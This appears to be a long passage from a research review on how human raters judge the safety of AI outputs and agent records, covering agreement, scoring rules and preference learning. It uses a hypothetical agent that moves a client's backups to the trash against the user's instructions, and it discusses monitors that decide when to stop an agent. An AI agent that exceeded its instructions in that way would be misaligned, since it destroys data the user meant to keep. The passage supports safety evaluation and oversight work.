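The clause method would keep a large lead on the stories, but it would have only a small lead on the ordinary medical summaries and would lose on the last group.

A safety trial could compare segment-by-segment rating with whole-output rating by giving small panels of raters the same total time per output. With 30 minutes, a panel might be one person who rates every segment, or two people who each rate the whole output. Each panel would use a rule fixed in advance to reach a single grade of safe or unsafe. Two panels per method would grade every output separately, and agreement would be how often a method's two panels gave the same grade. Both methods would then have the same outputs, the same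 base rate and the same kind of final grade.

The raters should come from one pool, use both methods in random order and never see the same output twice. They should always be able to see the whole output, because otherwise the trial would mix up the effect of rating segments with the effect of hiding context.

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so the researchers would also need outputs where they know the right answer. They could write two versions of each output, identical except for a planted harm, and show each rater only one. Some harms should sit inside a single segment, such as a wrong dose for a child. Others should depend on two distant segments, such as one that gives the adult dose and another that says to give a child "the same amount". A third group should come from leaving out a necessary warning. Specialists would have to check that the harmful versions are dangerous and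 that the safe versions have no faults of their own.

A panel should get credit for catching a harm only if it names that harm. If a rater flags the paragraph on fluids but misses the harmful dose, the final grade is correct only by luck. Raters who grade the whole output would therefore need to give a short reason for an "unsafe" verdict.

By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 200 harmful outputs to distinguish a method that catches 80% of harms from one that catches 90%. With 200 safe versions as well, and two panels per method spending 30 minutes on each output, the rating would take 800 hours. If fewer raters each graded more outputs, the result would be less certain, because one unusually careful rater could shift it.

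Making half the outputs harmful keeps the trial affordable, but it may also make raters more alert than they would be at work. If only one output in 20 were harmful, the trial would need 4,000 outputs to include 200 harmful ones. A smaller second round with few harmful outputs could at least show whether raters start to skim, and whether they start sooner when they have 12 boxes to tick for each output.

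The trial should also report each type of harm separately, because segment raters might catch more wrong doses within a single segment but miss more of the dangerous pairs, and a combined figure could then show no difference. Researchers could test the extra question about the whole output in this trial too, by giving another group of segment panels the same 30 minutes with the question included. If those panels caught the distant pairs and still caught as many isolated errors, safety teams could add the question without paying for more of the raters' time.

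## How well raters find the unsafe part

Raters can agree on where the fault in an output is only if they are looking for the same thing. A request to find the unsafe part could refer to the segment that looks unsafe, the first unsafe segment, the point where the error began, or the last point at which someone could have prevented the harm.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete all backups older than 90 days, except those of one client, Hartley, and gives it an administrator password for the job. The record has 60 steps, and four of them matter here.

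| Step | What the agent does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Writes "delete all backups over 90 days old" in its notes | Where did the error begin? |
| 21 | Logs in with the administrator password | Which step looks unsafe? |
| 37 | Moves Hartley's backups to the trash | Which step is the first unsafe one? |
| 58 | Empties the trash | What was the last chance to prevent the harm? |

Step 14 is a mistake that hasn't damaged anything yet. Step 21 is harmless because the user authorized it, but a rater who sees it alone might well flag it. Step 37 breaks the user's instruction, but anyone could still restore the files. A monitor that checks each step before it runs could save the files as late as step 58. Four careful raters who each answered a different question could appear to disagree completely.

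The three landmarks that Gu and colleagues use cover most of this. The signal is step 14, where anyone who compares the agent's note with the instruction can already see that the exception is missing. The boundary is step 37, and the last preventable step is 58. An error can also begin before its signal. If the agent had confused Hartley with another client while reading a file that the record doesn't show, nobody could have noticed the mistake at that step.

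The landmarks matter because the best response changes as the harm gets closer. To train their monitor, Gu and colleagues score each decision by its timing. Between the signal and the boundary, asking the user for clarification earns 1 point and stopping the agent earns 0.5. At the boundary, if there is still time to prevent the harm later, stopping earns 1 and asking earns 0. At the last preventable step, stopping earns 1 and asking loses 1. Letting the agent continue loses 1 at every stage from the signal onward. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, placed the landmarks, so this work doesn't show whether people would agree on them.

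### The first unsafe step in short records

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people agree on the first unsafe step. Its dataset, MobileRisk, has 204 records of agents operating Android phones, half safe and half unsafe. Half of the safe records are corrected versions of unsafe ones, so a rater can't reach the right verdict just by noticing a risky subject.

Two raters independently judged a random 20% of the records, or about 41. They agreed on whether a record was safe or unsafe with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, and their choices of the first unsafe step differed by 0.41 steps on average. Since these differences are whole numbers, the raters must have chosen the same step at least 59% of the time.

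The records were short, though. Most had 5 to 12 steps, and the most common length was 7. Two people picking steps at random from a 7-step record would be only 2.3 steps apart on average.

Annotators had also discarded incomplete records, records with personal information, and cases where they couldn't clearly define the unsafe behavior, leaving about 18% of the records. Sun and colleagues don't say how many of the discarded records were unclear cases, but removing those would make it easier to agree on the first unsafe step.

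The average presumably also leaves out the most serious disagreements, where one rater calls a record safe and the other calls it unsafe, because then there is no gap to measure. If half the sampled records were unsafe, a kappa of 0.78 means about 89% agreement, so the raters disagreed about whether four or five of the 41 records were safe.

### The root of a failure in long records

Raters agreed much less in a study of long records. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 records of agents that had failed at tasks such as repairing software, planning trips and using websites. The records averaged 156 steps. Raters looked for the root step, the earliest step that introduced a decisive error left unrepaired at the end. The 22 raters, graduate students in computer science, typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each record. A language model wrote summaries to help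 them navigate the records, without suggesting what had gone wrong.

At least two raters gave an answer for 294 of the records, which produced 310 pairs. The two raters chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

An exact match in 40% of pairs is far better than chance, since two people choosing at random from 156 steps would match less than 1% of the time. But of the 185 pairs that didn't match, only 31 were within five steps of each other.

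Raters probably chose different steps because they explained the failure differently. Many of the records involve teams of agents with separate roles, such as planning, acting and checking, and raters also named the role responsible. Two raters who blamed the same role chose the same step 59.0% of the time, with a median gap of zero, compared with 3.8% of the time and a median gap of 42 steps when they blamed different roles.

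One of the travel records shows how raters could reach different answers. The user wanted a three-day trip for less than $1,200. At steps 73 to 77, the accommodation agent recorded the nightly prices of five places to stay as totals for two nights. One of the five, listed at $317, went into the final plan. Other agents approved the budget, and one corrected a separate arithmetic mistake without noticing this one. Two nights would cost $634, and with $596 for flights the plan came to $1,230 before food.

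The official answer is step 73, the first of the five notes. But the agent didn't note the place it chose until step 74, so a rater could reasonably pick that step. Another rater might blame the agent that approved the budget, but the researchers' rules exclude that answer because failing to catch an error doesn't count as introducing it. Under the same rules, if one agent hands off a task to another with an instruction that already contains the mistake, the root is the instruction, not the step that carries it out.

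Training may help raters apply such rules. In a practice round on 100 records, 24.7% of pairs of raters chose the same step. The researchers then refined how raters searched the records and wrote down evidence, but kept the same definition of a root step. Agreement later rose to 40.3%, perhaps because of that practice or because the later records were easier.

### Why the two studies differ

Length probably makes the fault harder to find, because a 156-step record contains more places to look and more to remember than a 7-step one. But several other things also changed between the two studies, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to length alone.

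Raters looking for the first unsafe step were answering a different question from raters looking for a root cause. To find the first unsafe step, a rater asks whether each action broke a rule, and can often tell from the record up to that point. To find a root cause, the rater has to read to the end, see which errors were never corrected, and judge which of them mattered. Even researchers who study failed agents don't all mark the same step. Most of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues compare mark the earliest decisive error. One instead marks the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and another marks three points: the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign.

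A failed task also isn't necessarily unsafe. The over-budget trip was a failure, but it hasn't hurt anyone because the user can still reject the itinerary. Under MobileRisk's rules, an agent that gets stuck without causing damage is safe. An agent can also finish its job unsafely, as when the backup agent deletes every old file and reports success. Agreement on why a task failed therefore doesn't show how well the same raters would agree on where harm occurred.

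*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of length because its raters answered the same question about shorter and longer records. It used 400 failed customer-service records, averaging 29 steps, and 86 failed coding records, averaging 120. For each record, three raters named the earliest mistake that directly caused the failure. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding.

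| Records | Typical length | What raters looked for | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks | 5–12 steps | First unsafe step | At least 59% exact, average gap 0.41 steps |
| Failed customer service | 29 steps | Earliest decisive error | 91.2% exact |
| Failed coding | 120 steps | Earliest decisive error | 66.7% exact |
| Failed tasks of five kinds | 156 steps | Earliest decisive error that nobody repaired | 40.3% exact |

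This comparison supports the idea that longer records are harder, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because code may also be harder to follow than a conversation about a flight booking.

To help them, the raters were also shown which requirements or software tests the agent had failed, and three language models had each suggested where the critical mistake was. These suggestions may have drawn raters toward the same steps. No single model seems to have determined the results, since the models matched the final answer on only 31% to 56% of coding records and 53% to 77% of customer-service records. Still, the help is one reason not to conclude that 36 extra steps caused the drop from 66.7% to 40.3%.

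Choosing one decisive error is hard partly because failed records contain many other errors. Qi and colleagues had three raters inspect every step of 50 failed records from two older datasets. All three raters marked the same 381 steps as errors, an average of 7.6 per record, although each record had only one critical error. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and the rest had no effect.

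Agreement between raters (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54 on which steps contained errors and 0.38 on what happened to those errors. Asking raters to flag every bad step therefore doesn't easily solve the problem of choosing one. Both figures are lower than the 0.67 for finding the critical error in coding records, but the 0.67 excludes some of the records that people rated.

### Dropping the disputed records

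Raters judged 110 coding records. In 24 of them, each of the three raters chose a different step. Qi and colleagues removed those 24 and calculated agreement on the remaining 86.

We can work out how much difference that made. Three raters form three pairs, so 86 records give 258 pairs. Of these, 66.7%, or 172, chose the same step. The 24 dropped records add another 72 pairs, none of which matched. Agreement on all 110 records was therefore

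$$\frac{172}{258 + 72} = \frac{172}{330} = 52.1\%$$

Kappa would fall by about the same amount, because two people choosing at random from 120 steps almost never match.

Selecting records this way also guarantees at least 33% agreement, however poor the raters are, because every remaining record has at least one matching pair out of three. An average of 66.7% means that all three raters agreed on half of the 86 records and only two agreed on the other half. The breakdown for the original 110 records is more informative than a kappa of 0.67: all three raters agreed on 39%, only two agreed on another 39%, and no two agreed on the remaining 22%.

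The paper's main text reports that majority voting gave usable labels for 91.9% of the coding records. According to the appendix, that figure is for a different label, which records what the mistake contradicted, such as the user's instructions or an earlier observation.

Dropping disputed records makes sense when testing software, because a test needs answers that people accept. But it doesn't show how well raters would do on new records, which a safety team can't drop just because three people disagree about them.

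Zhang and colleagues also excluded 60 of 1,200 records from their dataset for problems such as unresolved ambiguity. They calculated agreement from the raters' original answers, before two experts settled the disagreements. But all 294 records in that calculation have a final official answer, so even the 40.3% figure may leave out some of the hardest cases.

Disputed answers can still be useful for comparing systems. For those 294 records, the researchers picked one rater's answer per record at random and scored six automated methods against it. They repeated this 10,000 times, and their own method found the most root steps every time. On the full dataset, it found the official root step in only 24.1% of records. That result is less poor than it seems, because two people chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs.

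### Judging a step that someone else has chosen

Raters have an easier job if someone else has already found the step. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, cut agent records off at a point where a risky decision was coming and had a language model write the agent's next thought and action. Three people then judged samples of these thoughts and actions:

| What the raters judged | Options | Samples | Observed agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
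|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far the thought recognizes the risk | 4 | 82 | 63.8% | 0.512 |
| What type of action it is | 6 | 77 | 78.4% | 0.729 |
| Whether the action is safe | 2 | 84 | 88.9% | 0.759 |

The alpha of 0.759 for a single action is close to the kappa of 0.78 for a complete phone record, so knowing exactly which step to judge doesn't seem to have removed the disagreement about what counts as safe. The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers deliberately included examples on which AI judges had split. But their definition of a safe action also refers to a written description of the risk in each scenario, which narrows the question.

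Thoughts were harder to judge than actions. The rating scale separates thoughts that mention a risk as a plain fact from those that treat it as a reason for concern, and one sentence may not show which it is. For example, an agent about to shut down a computer might write that an intensive-care monitor is running on it. Shang and colleagues use the thought ratings mainly for diagnosis and base their main conclusions on actions. A safety team should be similarly careful about grading an agent on its written reasoning.

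Raters can also identify what kind of failure occurred without identifying the step where it happened. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels complete agent records this way, giving each unsafe record one label for the source of the risk (8 options), one for how the agent failed (14) and one for the resulting harm (10). To check the labels, three people independently labelled 50 unsafe records. On average, they matched the official answer 84.7% of the time for both the source and the harm, and 67.3% of the time for how the agent failed.

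These percentages measure agreement with an answer key, not between raters. Two people who each match the key 67.3% of the time could agree with each other on as few as 35% of the records, or on all of them if they made the same mistakes.

In a separate check of all 1,000 records, reviewers corrected only 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but 165 of the more detailed labels, about 11% of those attached to unsafe records. The source of the risk was one of the easier labels to match, and it can be nearly as useful to a developer as a step number. If raters agree that a malicious instruction entered through a tool's output, the developer knows what to protect against, even if they disagree about when the agent should have noticed it.

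### How to score a location

Exact match is the simplest way to score how closely two raters agree on a step. It gives 1 if they chose the same step and 0 otherwise. This can be too strict. In the travel record, the agent wrote all five notes in a single output, so raters who chose steps 73 and 74 found the same mistake but would score 0.

With a tolerance, two answers match if they are no more than a set number of steps apart. Zhang and colleagues use five, and warn that a fixed tolerance means different things in records of very different lengths. Two random choices would fall within five steps of each other 7% of the time in a 156-step record, but 96% of the time in a 7-step record, where the score would be almost meaningless. In the fever answer, segments 4 and 9 are five apart, so with a tolerance of five, a rater who flagged the adult dose and another who flagged "the same amount" would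 be counted as agreeing on the location.

A distance penalty gives partial credit for near misses. Sun and colleagues use this formula to compare a detector's answer with the correct one, and it works equally well for two raters:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{gap in steps}}{3}\right)$$

Two raters score 1 if they chose the same step, 0.67 if their choices are one step apart, 0.33 if they are two apart, and 0 if they are three or more apart. The detector scores 1 for correctly calling a safe record safe, and 0 for a missed danger or a false alarm. These rules prevent a method from doing well by naming a step only when the answer is obvious.

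A team could also report the average gap, but very different results can produce the same average. If nine pairs of raters match exactly and the tenth pair is 100 steps apart, the average gap is 10 steps. It is also 10 steps if all ten pairs are 10 steps apart. In the first case, the team has one record to investigate, while in the second, no pair of raters chose the same step. Reporting the share of exact matches and the share of pairs more than 20 steps apart would distinguish the two cases. The team should also report how many records had no agreed location and keep those records in the total.

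None of these scores depends on whether an answer was too early or too late. That is usually fine for studying a finished record, but it can be badly wrong for a monitor that has to stop an agent. In the backup example, suppose the correct answer is the last preventable step, 58. A monitor that intervenes at step 57 saves Hartley's files, and one that intervenes at step 59 doesn't, but the distance penalty gives both a score of 0.67. A better test for a monitor is whether it intervenes between the signal and the last preventable step, which here means anywhere from step 14 to step 58.

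## Turning segment ratings into one grade

Raters may all agree that segment 9 of the fever answer is unsafe and the other 11 segments are safe, but that doesn't settle the grade. The same 12 ratings can pass the answer or fail it, depending on the combination rule. The common rules answer different questions:

| Rule | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Average of the segments | How good is the output overall? |
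| Worst segment | How bad does it get? |
| Unsafe if any segment is | Does it contain anything unsafe? |
| Severity-weighted total | How much is wrong, counting serious faults more? |
| Segment ratings plus a whole-output rating | Is it unsafe for any reason, including one that no single segment shows? |

Averaging segment ratings works well for grading quality, because a translation with one clumsy sentence in 20 is still a good translation. In the data that Grundkiewicz and colleagues analyzed, the average segment score had the highest correlation with the document score (0.92, against 0.74 for the worst segment's score). But an output with one unsafe segment in 20 would average 95% safe, and a parent who followed the unsafe segment could still be harmed.

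The average also doesn't show how many outputs are unsafe. Suppose one model writes 20-segment outputs that each contain exactly one unsafe segment, and another writes one entirely unsafe output for every 19 safe ones. Both average 95% safe segments, but all of the first model's outputs are unsafe, compared with 5% of the second model's.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for chatbots talking to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Each conversation has a checklist of 6 to 20 criteria, which clinicians weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the criteria by weight, but met every criterion in only 40.4% of conversations. The medians across models were 71.4% and 2.3%. These figures count criteria, not segments. Missing one criterion doesn't necessarily make a reply dangerous, so requiring every criterion would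 be too strict for a safety grade. A team could instead name the few criteria that every reply must meet.

The worst-segment rule avoids the averaging problem. In *MT-Bench-101* (2024), a test of chatbot conversations, the lowest-scoring turn sets the score for the whole conversation, because one failed reply can compromise the rest. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) similarly takes the highest severity in any category of harm, on a scale from 0 to 5. It doesn't add severities, because the levels only rank harms, so two harms at level 2 don't make a level 4. It also counts the categories with a problem, since the maximum alone doesn't show whether there was one serious fault or several.

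One rule grades an output as unsafe if any segment is unsafe, so the worst segment determines a yes-or-no grade. Sun and colleagues apply this rule to windows of steps in phone records. Required content needs the opposite rule, where one segment is enough to meet the requirement. For example, advice on when to call a doctor has to appear only once, so 11 segments can lack it if the twelfth includes it.

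### False alarms add up

Suppose an output has 20 safe segments, and a rater wrongly flags 2% of safe segments, each independently of the others. The chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} = 0.33$$

A rater who is right about 98% of safe segments therefore fails a third of safe outputs. The same rater fails 95% of safe 150-step agent records. Dividing an output into more segments makes a safe output more likely to fail unless the false-flag rate per segment also falls.

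One solution is to use three raters and count a segment as unsafe only if at least two flag it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm on one segment is

$$3(0.02)^2(0.98) + 0.02^3 = 0.00118$$

and the chance of one anywhere in 20 segments is about 2.3%. Detection improves as well. If each rater catches an unsafe segment 70% of the time, at least two of the three catch it 78% of the time:

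$$3(0.7)^2(0.3) + 0.7^3 = 0.78$$

| Flags needed on a segment | Safe outputs that fail | Unsafe segments caught |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's, working alone | 33% | 70% |
| Any one of three | 70% | 97% |
| Two of three | 2.3% | 78% |
| All three | 0.02% | 34% |

The difference is large when few outputs are unsafe. Among 1,000 outputs, 50 of which have one unsafe segment, a single rater would catch 35 of the 50 and also fail about 316 safe outputs. A two-of-three vote would catch 39 and fail about 22 safe outputs.

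The 70% is an assumption, but real figures aren't far from it. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, replaced parts of translations with random words and checked whether raters marked the damage. Raters marked it 56% of the time with one method and 76% with another. A two-of-three vote would raise those rates to 59% and 85%. If each rater caught fewer than half of the unsafe segments, voting would lower the detection rate, for example from 40% to 35%.

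The raters also have to vote on each segment before the ratings are combined into a grade. If each rater grades the whole output and the team takes the majority grade, about 26% of safe outputs still fail. This happens because a single mistaken flag makes a rater fail the output, and a majority can fail it even if they flagged different segments.

But votes can split between segments. Suppose that when raters notice the dosing error, they flag segment 9 two-thirds of the time and segment 4 otherwise. The chance that two of them flag the same segment then falls from 78% to 59%. A team can recover the lost votes by asking for a reason with each flag and counting flags together when they describe the same harm.

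### When raters make the same mistake

These gains depend on the raters making independent mistakes. Suppose all three raters wrongly flag the same 1% of safe segments, perhaps because those segments mention an overdose in order to warn against it. Each rater still flags 2% of safe segments, but half of those flags are now shared. The two-of-three vote then fails about 19% of safe outputs, up from 2.3%. If the raters shared every mistake, the vote would fail 33%, the same as with a single rater.

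Shared blind spots also limit detection. Suppose each rater still catches 70% of unsafe segments, but 20% are ones that nobody on the panel would recognize. Three raters catch 77%, almost the same as before, so the problem is easy to overlook. With nine raters, a majority would catch 90% if they were independent, but at most 80% if they shared this blind spot. If every rater sees segment 9 of the fever answer without segment 4, even a large panel may pass segment 9 unanimously.

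Some evidence suggests that majority voting removes individual raters' mistakes. Rein and colleagues found that a panel of three AI judges agreed more with the majority vote of three clinicians (kappa of about 0.82) than with individual clinicians (about 0.73). This doesn't show whether the clinicians ever made the same mistake.

Adding a pharmacist may help more than adding several general raters, but under a two-of-three rule the other two raters can outvote the pharmacist on an error that only a pharmacist would notice. It is better to send every flag to a specialist, even if only one rater raised it, and let the specialist decide which flags count. With three raters and 20 safe segments, the specialist would have to check about 1.2 false flags per output. If the raters' misses were independent, at least one rater would flag 97% of unsafe segments.

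### Rating only some of the segments

LongEval tested the shortcut of rating a random half of the segments. If an output has one unsafe segment, this shortcut leaves it unread half the time, so a rater who catches 70% of the unsafe segments they read would detect it only 35% of the time. If three of 20 segments are unsafe, the chance of skipping all three falls to about 11%.

A rater who reads only some of the segments is more likely to miss an error that depends on two segments than an error contained in one. If a rater reads six of the fever answer's 12 segments, the chance that they include both segment 4 and segment 9 is 23%.

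A team with two raters can at least divide the segments between them. If each rater draws ten of 20 segments at random, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them catches the only unsafe segment. If the second rater instead takes the ten that the first one skipped, the chance is 70% for the same amount of work.

Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* that translation companies check samples because checking everything is too expensive, but that errors aren't spread evenly through a text, so a sample can misrepresent the rest. Sampling works better for comparing systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) simulated different ways to allocate 900 segment ratings. System scores were more accurate when the ratings covered three consecutive sentences in each of many documents than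 when they covered more of fewer documents.

Rating only some of the segments in each output works for estimating the average share of unsafe segments. It doesn't work for estimating the share of unsafe outputs, because an output can look safe when its unsafe segments weren't rated. For that estimate, a team that can rate only half its segments should rate every segment in half of its outputs.

### Severity weights and who sets them

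Many translation evaluations use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which raters mark each error and give it a severity. A formula then turns the marks into penalty points. By default, a neutral remark gets 0, a minor error 1, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. Critical errors make the whole text unfit for use or risk serious harm.

Lommel and colleagues let whoever sets up the evaluation choose these weights. *Preliminary Stage*, an MQM tutorial, assigns the choice to the translation's project manager, since an error can be critical in one project and minor in another. To set the pass mark, Lommel and colleagues suggest asking how many minor or major errors would be acceptable in 1,000 words. In their example, ten minor errors or two major ones are acceptable, so a text passes with up to 10 points per 1,000 words.

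Researchers have also chosen weights by testing them. Freitag and colleagues fixed a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and kept 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell translation systems apart. They gave 25 points to a segment too garbled to analyze and 0.1 to a minor punctuation error. They dropped the critical level because they expected raters to disagree about the line between major and critical errors. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights and found that 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable ranking, although the correlation was only 0.27.

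Stable rankings are a poor reason to choose a weight for safety, because a weight can produce them by giving little influence to rare, serious errors, the ones a safety grade should catch. A safety team would do better to ask doctors or other specialists how many minor faults are as bad as one critical fault. If they say no number is, a critical fault should fail the output automatically. Lommel and colleagues note that many translation systems already do this.

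Raters also need clear severity levels. In the medical risk scale above, "stop your insulin" is an example of level 5, and suggesting a saline rinse is one of level 1. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that two levels are too coarse because some errors fall between minor and major, and they use five. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) takes a four-level scale from the WMT guidelines and scores a segment by adding up the levels of its errors, so the most serious error counts only four times as much as the slightest.

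When raters disagree about severity, Freitag and colleagues average their scores. If one of three raters calls a wrong dose critical and the others miss it, the average penalty is 8.3 points, less than the penalty for two major errors. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) instead uses the more severe of two clinicians' labels. That rule is sensible there because the clinicians were labelling advice already known to be bad. If it were applied to ordinary segments, one mistaken rater could fail a safe output.

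A pass mark may also need resetting for new raters. When Popov and colleagues had in-house raters repeat WMT's method on the same kind of material, those raters marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in the WMT ratings. Far more translations would fail an error limit set for WMT's raters if the in-house group rated them.

### The fever answer under each rule

This example compares three answers, each 2,400 words long and divided into 12 segments. In the first, the fever answer, raters mark segment 9 as critical. The second is the answer whose doses in segments 3 and 10 are each correct but add up to too much paracetamol. The third has minor faults in six segments, such as repetition, but nothing that could hurt anyone.

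| Rule | Adult dose for a child | Paracetamol twice | Six minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (share of segments without a fault) | 92% | 100% | 50% |
| Worst segment | Critical | No fault | Minor |
| Unsafe if any segment is | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| MQM points per 1,000 words, with a limit of 10 | 10.4, fails | 0, passes | 2.5, passes |
| Segment ratings plus a whole-output question | Unsafe | Unsafe, if the rater connects the doses | Safe |

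The average ranks the answers backwards, giving the only harmless one the lowest score. The MQM rule narrowly fails the fever answer, but another 100 words of harmless advice would bring it down to 10.0 points, enough to pass.

Dividing by length causes that problem, but Kocmi and colleagues point out that without the division, repeating a text along with its errors doubles its penalty. *LQM* (2026) uses the weights 1, 5 and 25 and subtracts the penalty per word from a perfect score, which would give the fever answer 99 out of 100.

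Even a very large weight doesn't solve this. The formula in the Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) multiplies minor errors by 50, major errors by 150 and critical errors by 1,500. With an ordinary weight for the type of error, one critical error lowers the mark of a 1,500-character sample from 100 to 0. In the fever answer, which would have about 14,400 characters, the same error would leave a mark of 90. An automatic fail for critical errors works at any length, and the team can still use points to compare the answers that pass.

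Raters can catch the paracetamol overdose only through the whole-output question. That question also lets them catch missing advice, which may be the more common danger. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate the possible actions in 100 medical cases, then tested AI systems' recommendations. More than 80% of severe errors came from leaving out an appropriate action.

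An overall rating also gives raters another chance to record a problem. When Kocmi and colleagues damaged translations with random words, raters using their method marked more errors in the damaged version in only 54% of cases, but gave it a lower overall score in 86%.

A safety team should treat the whole-output rating as one more item that can fail the output, not average it with the segment ratings, which would dilute it. If raters wrongly answer "unsafe" 2% of the time and the two-of-three rule applies, adding this item to 20 segments raises the false-alarm rate only from 2.3% to about 2.5%.

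### Checking a rule against expert verdicts

The MQM tutorial judges a scoring method by how well it predicts what experts will say about a translation. Kocmi and colleagues did a related check by finding the error weights that best matched raters' overall scores. The best weight for a major error was 4.8, very close to the usual 5. But each rater had just marked the errors and could see them while choosing the overall score, so some of that match comes from the rating procedure itself.

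Overall scores and error totals can disagree even when they come from the same people. Popov and colleagues had professional translators score each translation overall and mark its errors, for eight translations of each text, including one human translation. The human translation ranked first on overall scores, by only 0.07 points out of 100, but third on weighted errors. Rein and colleagues acknowledge having only weak evidence that their checklist score matches clinicians' overall judgment of a reply.

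For a safety grade, the experts should judge complete outputs without seeing the segment ratings. The team can then apply each rule to those ratings and separately count the unsafe outputs it passes and the safe outputs it fails. Overall accuracy isn't enough because any lenient rule will score high on it when unsafe outputs are rare.

The team should choose the rule on one set of outputs and test it on another, since the best of many options may have scored highest partly by luck. Rein and colleagues did this when they picked the best of 455 panels of AI judges. The panel's kappa with the clinicians was 0.732 on the tasks used to choose it and 0.726 when they tested the selection on held-out tasks.

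The test set also needs plenty of unsafe outputs, because a rule that catches all 100 unsafe outputs in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. When the rule's grade differs from the experts' grade, someone should reread the output, because an expert can also skim 2,400 words and miss the dose.

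## Learning from comparisons of short clips in robotics

Segment ratings can also train a system. A formula for a good backflip is hard to write, but most people can watch two attempts and say which is better. Robotics researchers therefore ask raters to compare short clips of a robot's behavior, train a reward model on their choices, and use that model to train the robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the version that most later work builds on. Developers of language models have since applied the same method to text.

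### From a choice to a reward

The robot starts out moving more or less at random. Software picks two clips from its attempts, and a rater chooses the better one, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell". The reward model gives each moment of behavior a number, its reward. Training adjusts these numbers so that the clips people prefer have higher totals. If $R_A$ is the sum of the rewards in clip A and $R_B$ the sum in clip B, the model's predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

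$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. It works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup, and each clip has three moments. The reward model currently gives clip A rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, and clip B 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The totals are 2.0 and 1.0, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{1}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72} = 0.73$$

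If the rater picks A, training changes the model only a little. If the rater picks B, which the model gave a 27% chance, training makes a larger change, lowering the rewards in A and raising those in B. Christiano and colleagues also allow for careless answers by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time, which would lower the predicted probability for A from 0.73 to 0.71. Ties count as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" answers are excluded.

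A single choice between two clips doesn't show which moment decided it, so it pushes every reward in a clip in the same direction by the same amount. Over many comparisons, though, people will keep rejecting clips in which the arm knocks over the cup, and the model can learn to give that moment a low reward. Clip comparisons can therefore help with localization even though nobody rated individual moments.

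Adding up the rewards is a combination rule that, like averaging, lets good moments cancel out a bad one, unless the model has learned a large enough penalty for the bad one.

The robot then trains by reinforcement learning, trying variations and favoring those that earn more of the learned reward. Raters keep comparing new clips as its behavior changes, because the robot can find behavior that the reward model wasn't trained to evaluate. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

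Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's real reward formula. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The method did better than ordinary training on the driving game Enduro, because raters rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, but the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The team also used 900 comparisons to teach the one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, though no reward formula existed for that task.

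To see how much rater error affected the results, the researchers had software answer the same kind of question using the real reward formula. On the robot tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the software. On most of the games, 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as 3,300 from the software. The researchers suggest that the human comparisons were less useful because raters made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at an uneven pace. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so these ratios are rough.

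### How long a clip should be

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds to answer. Single frames would have been simpler, but in the robot tasks the reward model learned much less from the same number of single-frame comparisons. Longer clips were more useful than shorter ones, but their usefulness increased less than in proportion to their length.

With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

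A safety team could choose a segment length for agent records in the same way. Suppose a rater needs 60 seconds to get oriented in a record and then 10 seconds per step. Rating a single step from a new record each time takes 70 seconds per step, while rating ten consecutive steps together takes 16. The larger segment saves time, but its rating locates a problem less precisely.

Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than 10 times as many hours of human work. Their tasks were also much more complex, so this doesn't show whether a robot learns more per hour of rating from clips or from whole trajectories.

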